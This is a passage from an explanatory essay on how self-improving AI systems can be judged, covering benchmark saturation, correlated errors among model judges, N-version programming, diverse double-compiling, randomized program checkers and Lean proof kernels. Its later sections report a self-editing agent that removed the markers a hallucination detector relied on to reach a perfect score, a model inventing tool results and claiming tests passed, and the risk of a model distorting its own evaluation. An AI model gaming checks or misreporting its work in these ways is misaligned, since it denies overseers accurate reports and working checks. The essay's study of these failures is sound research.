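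Some gains do carry over to hidden tests. The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes HarnessOpt-Bench, in which agents try to improve their own *harness* (the prompts, tools and code around a language model). A separate system then tests the result on hidden tasks. In 111 runs with five models and four kinds of task, the results varied sharply with both the model and the task. The post also describes a simpler program, autoresearch, which tried about 700 changes to the training of a small language model. About 20 of them carried over, and together they cut the training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The program needed a good test to tell those 20 from the rest.

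The agents that Lu and colleagues tested could also check their work on visible questions before a final hidden test. They rarely matched agents built by human engineers, and the same model could do well in one run and badly in the next. A single good result on a hidden test is therefore weak evidence that the system can reliably improve itself.

### Choosing a test and knowing when to replace it

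An answer key may be beyond the candidate's influence, but someone still has to choose the questions. *RSI-Bench*, a new benchmark for self-improving agents, has 110 tasks planned or completed. A specialist proposes each task and runs a weak and a strong solution to set the scoring scale. A developer separates the visible data from the hidden data, and a reviewer checks for ways the answers could leak. In a final review, someone reads the complete record of one agent's attempt to see whether its score changed for a good reason. An agent taking the test can practise on the visible data for as long as its budget allows, but it gets only one run on the hidden data.

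The single run prevents the agent from adapting to the hidden test, but the people who build the next agent can still learn from the published score. If many teams choose their designs by their results on the same benchmark, the field as a whole is reusing it, as image researchers did with ImageNet. That turned out well for ImageNet, but its users weren't submitting programs designed to search for whatever raises a score.

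A benchmark also stops being useful when candidates get nearly everything right, which is called *saturation*. Suppose the current version answers 98% of 500 questions correctly. A candidate that makes half as many mistakes will get only five more right. Even if those are the only five questions on which the two differ, an equally good candidate would get all five right by chance one time in 32. The test is also more likely than not to miss a defect that spoils one answer in 1,000.

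Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model saturated a cybersecurity benchmark, scoring about 100% when it had up to 30 attempts at each task. Anthropic wrote that it could no longer use its current benchmarks to track progress in this area, and it was already working on harder ones. A team can usually see that a test is saturated because the scores stop changing, but it is harder to notice that a test has stopped measuring what matters while the scores are still rising.

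The model had also roughly reached the point where automated tests could no longer rule out that it could do an AI researcher's job. The company therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. It said that future assessments might have to rely more on expert judgment. The survey asked about something staff could observe in their daily work, but people's impressions of AI tools can be badly wrong, as the developers' were in METR's first trial.

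*Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that a fully self-improving system would have to make its own tests harder as it got better, without making them easier to cheat. Its author knows of no public system that does this.

Developers already use the models they are testing to help with the tests. Anthropic reported that its staff, working under time pressure, had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a model with harmful aims could use this role to influence its own evaluation. It did not consider this a significant risk, partly because it thought its training was unlikely to produce such aims and partly because it had found no evidence of them. The second reason rests on test results, so it is only as reliable as those tests. A model could also distort its evaluation by mistake. If it misunderstood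 a question and then "corrected" the scoring software to match, the test would mark its wrong answer as right.

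## How independent is a second judge?

When a model might distort its own test, the natural remedy is to have a second judge grade it. Chen and colleagues rank a system's unaided judgment of itself as the weakest signal it could use to improve, and report that language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. But how much a second judge adds depends on how accurate it is and whether it errs on the same cases as the first.

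### What correlation costs

Two judges' errors are *independent* if learning that one judge is wrong about a case doesn't change the chance that the other is too. Judges who have never met can still make dependent errors. For example, two doctors who are strangers may make the same wrong diagnosis because they studied the same textbook.

Suppose each of two judges misses 10% of defects. If their errors are independent, only 1% of defects get past both. If they make exactly the same mistakes, 10% do, and the second judge has added nothing. For the cases in between, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share that both judges get wrong:

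p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two judges' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.4, both judges miss the same 4.6% of defects. The second judge still catches more than half of what the first one misses, but nearly five times as many defects get past both judges as would if their errors were independent.

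For larger panels, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how many independent judges a panel is worth. If every pair of judges has the same correlation φ, the average verdict of k judges is as unreliable as the average of

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent ones. The table gives some values.

| Judges on the panel | Worth at correlation 0 | At 0.2 | At 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
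| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

If the correlation between judges is φ, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/φ independent votes. At a correlation of 0.4, nine judges are equivalent to just over two independent votes, and adding another 91 judges adds less than half a vote.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, conjectured that independent teams would rarely make errors that coincide.

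Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Each of 27 students from two universities wrote a program that uses radar readings to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs had to pass a test of 200 inputs before running on a million more. Six never failed, and on average a program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000. But two or more programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

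Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* that a majority vote of three programs failed, on average, 19 times less often than a single program. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed more than 470 times less often.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson explain that many of the students' faults seemed unrelated and sometimes lay in quite different parts of the programs, yet they caused failures on the same inputs. A likely reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. But on a hard input there is a one-in-four chance that both fail,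 so they fail together on 0.25% of all inputs, a hundred times as often.

In general, let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a given input. The chance that two separately written programs both fail on a random input is

E(θ²) = E(θ)² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the value expected under independence, and the second measures how much the inputs vary in difficulty. The programs' failures are therefore correlated unless all inputs are equally hard. The same applies to judges of an upgrade, because a defect subtle enough to escape one careful judge will probably be hard for the next one to see.

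### The case for diverse designs

Avizienis and his colleagues blamed the students' methods. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which only one of the 82 faults removed before acceptance appeared in more than one program. Knight and Leveson replied that different faults can cause failures on the same input, so counting identical faults could not show whether failures were independent. They also cited a NASA project in which four universities produced 20 programs using a method much like their critics'. Those programs' failures were not independent either.

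The software engineer Les Hatton accepted the correlation but argued that three ordinary programs that vote are still more reliable than one excellent program, and cheaper for the reliability they give. The 19-fold gain supports his argument. Defenders can also point to Airbus flight-control computers and railway signalling, where diverse software ran for many years without a reported safety failure from a design fault. That record is encouraging, although nobody knows how well a single carefully written program would have done.

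Littlewood and colleagues doubt that the gain is always so large. In the NASA data, voting reduced failures only two- to fivefold in the four test conditions where single programs were most reliable, compared with 12-fold and 64-fold in the other two. If that pattern is typical, voting helps least when the programs are already good. But the students' programs showed nearly the opposite, with the most reliable ones gaining most. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that it is very hard to tell in advance which pattern to expect.

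Another defence is to make the designs differ on purpose. If one method fails mainly on inputs that another handles easily, the two may fail together even less often than programs that fail independently. *The impact of diversity upon common cause failures* shows that this is possible in theory, but achieving it requires knowing which methods have different weaknesses.

Programs written by different authors in different languages can still fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. Combining five agent systems, 23 models and three languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. On the million inputs, programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many made the same geometric mistake. To decide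 whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

Voting by threes still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of the 387 comes from one very bad program, which had 10,469 failures and which two sound programs can easily outvote. The 131 is almost exactly what one would expect if 18 of the 48 programs shared a fault that shows on 419 inputs, the highest number of failures for any trio. A trio would then fail on those inputs whenever at least two of its members had the fault. If so, voting lowers the chance of failing on those inputs only from 37.5% for a single program to 31% for a trio.

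### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Language models often make the same mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random picks would have matched 33% of the time. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random picks. We should expect some agreement because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but those answers can mislead a judge as easily as the model it is judging.

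The overlap rises with ability. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, whoever made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with accuracy in 130 models. Its measure subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, so good models don't count as similar just because both are usually right. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Faulty answer keys might explain part of it, because when the key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer count as sharing a mistake.

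Two judges can share fewer errors even as the correlation between their errors rises. Suppose each judge goes from missing 10% of defects to missing 5%, while the correlation rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The share of defects that both miss falls from 4.6% to 3.1%, so the pair is more reliable. But the second judge adds less than before, because it catches only 38% of the first judge's misses, down from 54%.

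Kohli had a panel of nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong about 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

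The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, but someone choosing a judge may not know which model is best. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, but even where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

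Correlations between pairs can also understate the problem. If every model in a group fails on a question, choosing among their answers cannot produce a correct one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026), a study of 67 leading models, found that such questions were 2.5 to 8.3 times as common in open-ended mathematics and coding as expected from the correlations between pairs.

### Judges that favour their own kind

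Earlier studies found that language models acting as judges favour their own output, so some leaderboards leave the judge out of the ranking. To test whether this is enough, Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

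A judge can favour models like itself without recognising them. Suppose a judge answers 70% of questions correctly and marks other answers as correct only when they match its own. An exact copy of the judge will score 100%. A candidate that answers 90% correctly can score at most 80%, because on at least 20% of the questions it is right and the judge is wrong. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used models' answers as the key. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. A reasoner that used its old version as the judge in this way would reject some upgrades for correcting the old version's mistakes.

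### The second compiler

A second judge can work very well when it needs to lack only one particular fault. Thompson's altered compiler reinserted its hidden fault whenever it compiled itself, so its clean source code gave no warning. David A. Wheeler's method of diverse double-compiling exposes such a fault with the help of another compiler. Call the suspect compiler A, its published source code S and the second compiler B. Testers first confirm that A reproduces itself exactly when it compiles S, and then take three steps:

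1. They compile S with B. This produces a new compiler, X. Its binary code looks different from A's because B has its own way of translating, but X should do what S describes.
2. They compile S again, this time with X. This produces another compiler, Y.
3. They compare Y with A, byte by byte.

If A is clean, then A and X both do what S describes, so they translate S into the same binary and the files match. If A contains Thompson's alteration, it includes code that S does not specify. Nothing in B would add that code to X, so Y lacks it too and the files differ.

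B can be slow, produce clumsy code and have bugs in features that S never uses. It could even contain its own trap, as long as compiling S does not trigger it. B would hide the fault in A only if it inserted the same alteration, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. If B mistranslates S in some other way, the files will usually differ, which causes a false alarm but does not get a bad compiler approved. In his 2009 doctoral thesis, Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on several compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one.

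The method works because S says exactly what the compiler should do, and because a compiler can translate the same source the same way every time. A match shows only that the binary agrees with S, so someone still has to read S for faults. A trained AI model has no such source code to compare with its behaviour, and two sound reasoners may answer the same question differently. But we can still choose a judge because it lacks a particular fault. Even a mediocre forecaster that gave every report equal weight would expose the faster rule, because the two forecasts would differ whenever the reports conflicted.

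### Choosing whom to ask

The previous version of the reasoner is usually the easiest judge to get. It cannot have a fault that the upgrade introduced, but it has every fault that the upgrade inherited, and it probably has the same designers and much of the same training data. Using it to check for an inherited fault is like testing Thompson's compiler with an earlier copy that has the same backdoor. A much older version might be a better judge, even if it is less capable, because it may predate the fault.

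A less capable judge can still notice when a candidate contradicts itself. Gorbett and colleagues tested models on pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each accept both claims, a judge can tell that they share an error without knowing which number is larger. Depending on the data, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers did not contradict each other.

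Less capable judges can also help train better ones. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones across 15 language tasks. The smaller models had already trained on correct answers to each task, so they started out more accurate, averaging 79.2% against the larger models' 75.1%. After training, the larger models averaged 82.5%. They gained most when the smaller and larger models made different mistakes.

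A model from another company has different designers, but it has probably learned from much of the same public text, and perhaps from other models' output. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues read each model's verdicts from its internal activity and compared the models in pairs. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the verdicts a second way, the correlation also fell, but that share rose slightly. A more accurate judge from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family.

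People differ more from an AI model than another model does, and they can judge things the model may have no information about, such as whether the customer in the bridge example needs exact probabilities. Kohli estimated that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. This is probably too high, because the majority view of the same people defined the right answer, so a mistake that most of them made was not counted as a mistake. People and models can also find the same things hard. The students in 1986 and the AI agents in 2026 both made most of their shared errors in the geometric parts of the task. People are also slow, and they may repeat the candidate's mistakes if they rely on its own explanation of a change.

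A group can outvote a mistake that only a few of its members make, but not one that most of them share. Adding a member can also make the group less accurate. When Kohli removed one model whose errors closely matched those of two others, the panel's accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points. Members who discuss a case before they vote may also talk each other into the same error, so collecting their verdicts first is safer. Giving them different work may help even more. To check the forecaster's faster rule, one judge could reorder the reports, another could count past results, and a third could talk to the customer.

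## Can a small trusted part check the rest?

A second judge that is as complex as the candidate may share its faults. A much simpler judge has less room for faults, and it may still be able to check something more capable than itself, because checking an answer can take far less skill than finding it. Someone who factors 8,051 by trying one prime after another needs 23 divisions to discover that 83 goes into it. Someone who is given the answer, 83 times 97, can confirm it with one multiplication, whether it was calculated or guessed.

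A reasoner could therefore keep a *trusted core*, a small, unchanging part that checks the rest and is simple enough for people to verify by other means. Lenat's team did something similar in Eurisko by setting aside code that its rules could not modify.

### A quick test for a long multiplication

In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a simple way to check the multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers means multiplying each row's entries by the matching numbers in the list and adding up the results for that row. Multiplying two matrices A and B means doing this to A with every column of B. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the usual method takes a billion individual multiplications.

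Suppose a program claims that the product of A and B is C. Freivalds's test has four steps:

1. Toss a coin for each column of C and write down a list r of 0s and 1s.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two final lists differ.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The correct product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the program returns C, with the rows (4, 4) and (10, 9). If the coins give r = (0, 1), the second step produces (4, 8) and the third produces (4, 9), so the test rejects C. If they give (1, 0), both steps produce (4, 10) and the test misses the error. Two of the four possible lists expose the error.

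A wrong product passes a round with probability at most one half. Let D be the difference between the true product and C. If C is wrong, D has an entry d that is not zero. The test misses the error only if D times r is zero in every row. In the row that contains d, the total is d times one coin toss, plus a sum that depends on the other tosses. Once the other tosses are fixed, the two possible results of that one toss give totals that differ by d, so at most one of them is zero. The probability that a wrong product passes 20 rounds is therefore at most 1 in 1,048,576. For the large grids, 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, or 6% of the work of the usual method.

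Repeating the reasoner's own check helped little in the example of 1,000 candidates, because a defect that made the check miss an error once would make it miss that error every time. Here, each round uses fresh coin tosses, so it has at least an even chance of exposing any error. But the program must not be able to predict the tosses. If its author knew they would come out as (1, 0), the program could return the wrong product above and still pass the check.

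### Letting the suspect help

The computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan gave this idea a general definition in 1989. Their *program checker* takes a program and its answer for one input, and it may run the program on other inputs. The checker must almost always accept if the program is correct on every input, and almost always reject if the answer being checked is wrong, whatever the program does on other inputs.

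One of their checkers is for a program that decides whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points, like two maps of one railway with different station names. If the program answers "same", the checker uses further queries to work out which station matches which, then checks that the lines on the two maps match. If the program answers "different", the checker picks one of the maps at random, shuffles its station names and asks the program whether the result is the same network as the first map. If the maps really are different, a correct program's answer always shows which one was picked. If they are the same, the shuffled map contains no clue, so the program's answer has only a one-in-two chance of matching the pick. A false "different" has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 rounds.

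A program checker checks individual answers, not the program as a whole. A reasoner could therefore use a candidate upgrade for questions with checkable answers without deciding whether the candidate is better overall.

In 1990, Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that a faulty program can even help to correct its own answers. Their simplest case is a linear function, for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). It follows that

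f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. Suppose a program is meant to multiply a number from 0 to 99 by 7 and keep the last two digits. It gets 99 of the 100 inputs right, but for 12 it returns 48 instead of 84. Asking again about 12 will produce 48 every time. If the user instead picks r at random and gets 30, the program correctly returns 94 for 42 and 10 for 30, and the difference is 84.

The attempt fails only if r is 12 or 0, because then one of the two questions is about 12. In general, if a program errs on 1% of inputs, each of the two questions has a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer, so an attempt fails at most 2% of the time. A majority vote of five attempts with separate random numbers is wrong at most about once in 13,000 times, and a vote of nine at most about once in 2.7 million.

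The user also needs a reason to believe that errors are rare, and Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed that the program's own answers can provide one. The user picks random x and y and compares the program's answer for x + y with the sum of its answers for x and y. The program above fails this test about 3% of the time. A program that almost never fails must agree with some linear function on almost all inputs. That function may be the wrong one, because a program that multiplied by 8 would pass every time. To rule this out, the user has to know from another source that f(1) is 7 and compare that with the corrected answer for 1.

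Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to settle a man's honesty by asking him, but relying on a suspect program in this way is harmless under the following conditions:

- Someone has established, without the program's help, a rule that links the answer in doubt to the answers to other questions.
- The program errs on only a small share of randomly chosen questions.
- The check picks the questions at random, and the program's answer to one does not depend on what else the check has asked.
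- At least one fact about the correct answers comes from outside the program.
- The part that picks the numbers, adds them and compares the results works correctly, and the program cannot alter it.

The forecaster's faster rule fails the condition about rare errors. A sound forecast doesn't depend on the order of the reports, so the forecaster could read the six reports about the bridge in several random orders and take the most common result. But 19 of the 20 possible orders of favourable and unfavourable reports lead to 85%, and only one leads to the correct 67%, so the vote would confirm the error. The disagreement between the orders would still show that something was wrong, so the faulty rule can help the forecaster detect the error but not correct it.

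### Proofs of any length

Most problems don't have a structure as convenient as linearity. A more general way to make an answer easy to check is to require a proof with it. Thomas Hales, who proved Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, explains formal proofs in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Each step of a formal proof follows from the foundations of mathematics by a fixed rule of logic, and a computer usually checks the steps because there are so many.

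Lean, the system most popular with mathematicians, relies on a small program called the *kernel* for the final check of a proof. One typical rule lets a proof go from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B". To check such a step, the kernel only needs to confirm that the proof has already established the first two statements and that they have the right form. It doesn't need any information about where the proof is heading. The rest of Lean, which turns what people write into the detailed form the kernel requires, can contain mistakes without endangering the result.

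The source of the proof doesn't matter either, since the same kind of kernel can check proofs written by people or by AI. The formal proof of Kepler's conjecture took people about 20 work-years and runs to roughly 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI agents had written in 11 days.

Checking a long proof can still take a lot of computing power. Anthropic asked a mathematician to examine its proof, and he describes the attempt in Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His own computer ran out of memory, and he completed the check only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

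### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model with results on 372 mathematical problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI included Lean versions of many of the proofs, and according to Xena, around 45% of the papers have some Lean code.

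OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code.

This fits the idea that a kernel catches such errors, but it is weak evidence for it. The three withdrawals stem from a single mistake, and a mistake in a randomly chosen paper would have had a 55% chance of being in one without Lean code. The way the kernel works is a better reason to expect it to catch a sign error. If a step depends on a plus that should be a minus, no rule of logic permits the step, and the kernel rejects it however good the rest of the paper is.

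### When the kernel is wrong

A kernel is a program, and it can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1 always leads to 1. The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, which accepted it. Nanoda, a checker written separately in another programming language, also accepted it.

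In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson was sceptical of independent proof checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't start when the first one breaks down. He prefers designs that keep the kernel secure without storing proofs.

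Two days later, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, gave a more hopeful account in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The two checkers had different bugs, and the false proof had to get past both. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, but the copy that accepted the proof was a week old. An AI system specialised in cybersecurity then found several more mistakes in the official kernel, and Nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson's complaint, although these were faults found by deliberate search, not false theorems that mathematicians had believed.

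A third checker, Lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had adapted that part of its code from the kernel. Programs can also share flaws when nobody copied the design, as the students' and AI agents' programs showed.

Until 2026, Lean's record gave little cause for concern. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that nobody reported a bug of this kind in the kernel during the life of Lean 3, an earlier version. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that this changed when AI models became very good at finding bugs. He has not yet seen an AI agent exploit one without being asked to. Still, a clean record is less reassuring if the people looking for bugs were worse at finding them than the candidates now are.

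The developers responded by proving a kernel correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), also by de Moura, describes con-leche, a kernel that Anthropic's model Claude wrote and verified under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts is consistent, provided that set theory is. Such an assumption is necessary because no such system can prove its own consistency. Con-leche checks Lean's main library, about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds. In November 2026, mathematicians used it to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

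The official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct, so an old checker approved its own possible replacement. The old kernel may still contain bugs, but a bug would matter only if Claude's proof happened to depend on it. Anyone can also run the proof through other checkers. Lean's developers can state exactly what a kernel should do, whereas a reasoner that wants to become wiser usually can't state its aim so precisely.

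A correct kernel can still give wrong answers if the compiler, memory or processor is faulty. In 1994, a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium chips gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions, and a verified program that relied on those divisions would have got them wrong too. De Moura's team uses a translation of con-leche into Rust to guard against a faulty compiler, much as Wheeler used a second compiler. The team also provides a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory instead of giving a wrong answer.

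### Proving the wrong statement

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A careless version in Lean omits "positive". This version is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

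That mistake is harmless, because the kernel will never accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement true and easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose a reasoner has to prove that its candidate does at least as well as the current version on every hard question, but the definition of "hard" accidentally excludes all questions. The claim is then true of any candidate, since there is no question on which it could do worse, and the kernel will correctly accept a one-line proof.

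The length of the definitions largely determines how easy such mistakes are to find. In *On mass-produced math*, published four days after OpenAI's release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. But they see little room for trickery in one of the most important results, which rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the region where they could lie. Its statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. By contrast, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions.

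Sometimes the proof itself is evidence that the definitions are right. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the unusual groups among them, and it calls the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. If someone had defined one of those groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove.

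Lean code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with such code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

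A correct formal statement with a valid proof does not show that the written argument is valid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the proof in the paper. They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder, in general, than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. An AI that translates a flawed argument may silently replace it with a sound one. Such a mismatch matters a great deal to someone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse its method, and much less to someone who needs only the theorem. Similarly, a candidate may formally prove its answer without justifying the reasoning it describes in words.

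### What has no formal statement

Chen and colleagues rank formal proof highest among checks, and they observe that systems have improved themselves most convincingly where strong checks exist. Training a system on its own output works for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, but gets worse results elsewhere. They treat deciding what deserves evaluation as a separate problem that comes before any check and that a better verifier doesn't solve.

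Some claims about a candidate forecaster are exact enough for a trusted core to check. The core could reject any probability above 100%, confirm that the order of the reports doesn't affect the forecasts, and check that nobody has edited the record of past results. It could also recalculate the candidate's Brier score on 1,000 old questions and compare it with the current version's. A short program can do all this, and the candidate has no need to change it.

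The core cannot check whether a favourable report about the bridge should double the odds, because that depends on how journalists and builders behave. It also cannot choose the standard of success. Moser and colleagues had to define improvement by a score before they could prove theorems about it, and someone has to choose a score for the forecaster too. If the designers choose the number of hits, the core will approve the overconfident candidate, as an honest outsider would.

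## What happens when AI systems help to judge changes to themselves?

Most self-improving AI agents already have a fixed part that checks the rest. The agent proposes a change to its own code, a fixed program tests the changed agent, and a fixed rule determines whether later changes build on that version. Researchers have begun to let the agents do more of this work, including some of the judging.

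### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests where Schmidhuber's original design required proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a loop of four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. A language model reads the parent's test logs and proposes a new feature.
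3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new version on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The agent can edit its tools, its prompts and the order of its steps, but not the language model that powers it, the archive, the rule for picking parents or the benchmark. In one run it gave itself a kind of judge by making several attempts at a task and having a language model choose the best, but the benchmark score still determined whether this change counted as an improvement.

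The loop discards only versions that no longer work. A version that scores worse than its parent stays in the archive, and new versions may still be built from it. Two ancestors of the best agent in the main run scored worse than their parents, so a check that rejected every drop in the score would have cut off the line that led to that agent. An archive makes a wrong rejection less harmful because the loop can return to the rejected version later.

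At least some of the improvement was real. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with a newer one, the best agent solved 59.5% of the tasks and the starting agent 19.0%. On a second benchmark, which was not used in the run, the best agent scored 28.9% and the starting agent 14.2%. An agent that had evolved on the second benchmark gained less on the first, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

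### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to work on a fault in the language model. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a made-up use of a tool, with made-up results. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's software put markers in the record whenever a tool really ran. A model that was only imitating the record would probably copy the markers too, so a detector searched the model's own text for them. The highest possible score was 2. One version reached 1.67 by honest means, such as deleting invented results. Another reached 2 after only two edits by removing the markers, which it had been told to leave alone. The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer catch them.

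The agent changed the record that the detector read, not the detector itself, which the researchers had hidden from it. Eurisko's rule H59 had similarly falsified the list of discoverers. Hiding the detector did make such tricks less common, but the fixed part of a system has to include the records as well as the program that scores them. In this case, the software that runs the tools could have kept its own log where the agent could not reach it.

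The edit also looked innocent. It replaced the markers with a neater format, and a comment in the code described it that way. A reviewer who didn't know the markers' purpose could easily have approved it. The edit doesn't show whether the agent was trying to cheat or only tidying up, but the score was wrong either way.

### Editing the part that makes the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at editing itself. This is plausible because both tasks involve programming, but an agent that learned to write better poetry would not become better at changing its own code. The step that turns test logs into proposals was also fixed, and its designers wrote it for coding.

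*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite the whole program, including itself. The language model, the tasks and the scoring stay fixed, as does the method for choosing parents in the main experiments.

To test whether the meta agents had really improved, the researchers took some that had evolved on two other tasks, reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and had them build a grader for Olympiad mathematics. The meta agents could not change during the 50 rounds of this test. They typically produced a grader that matched the human grade 63% of the time, while the original meta agent typically produced one that scored zero.

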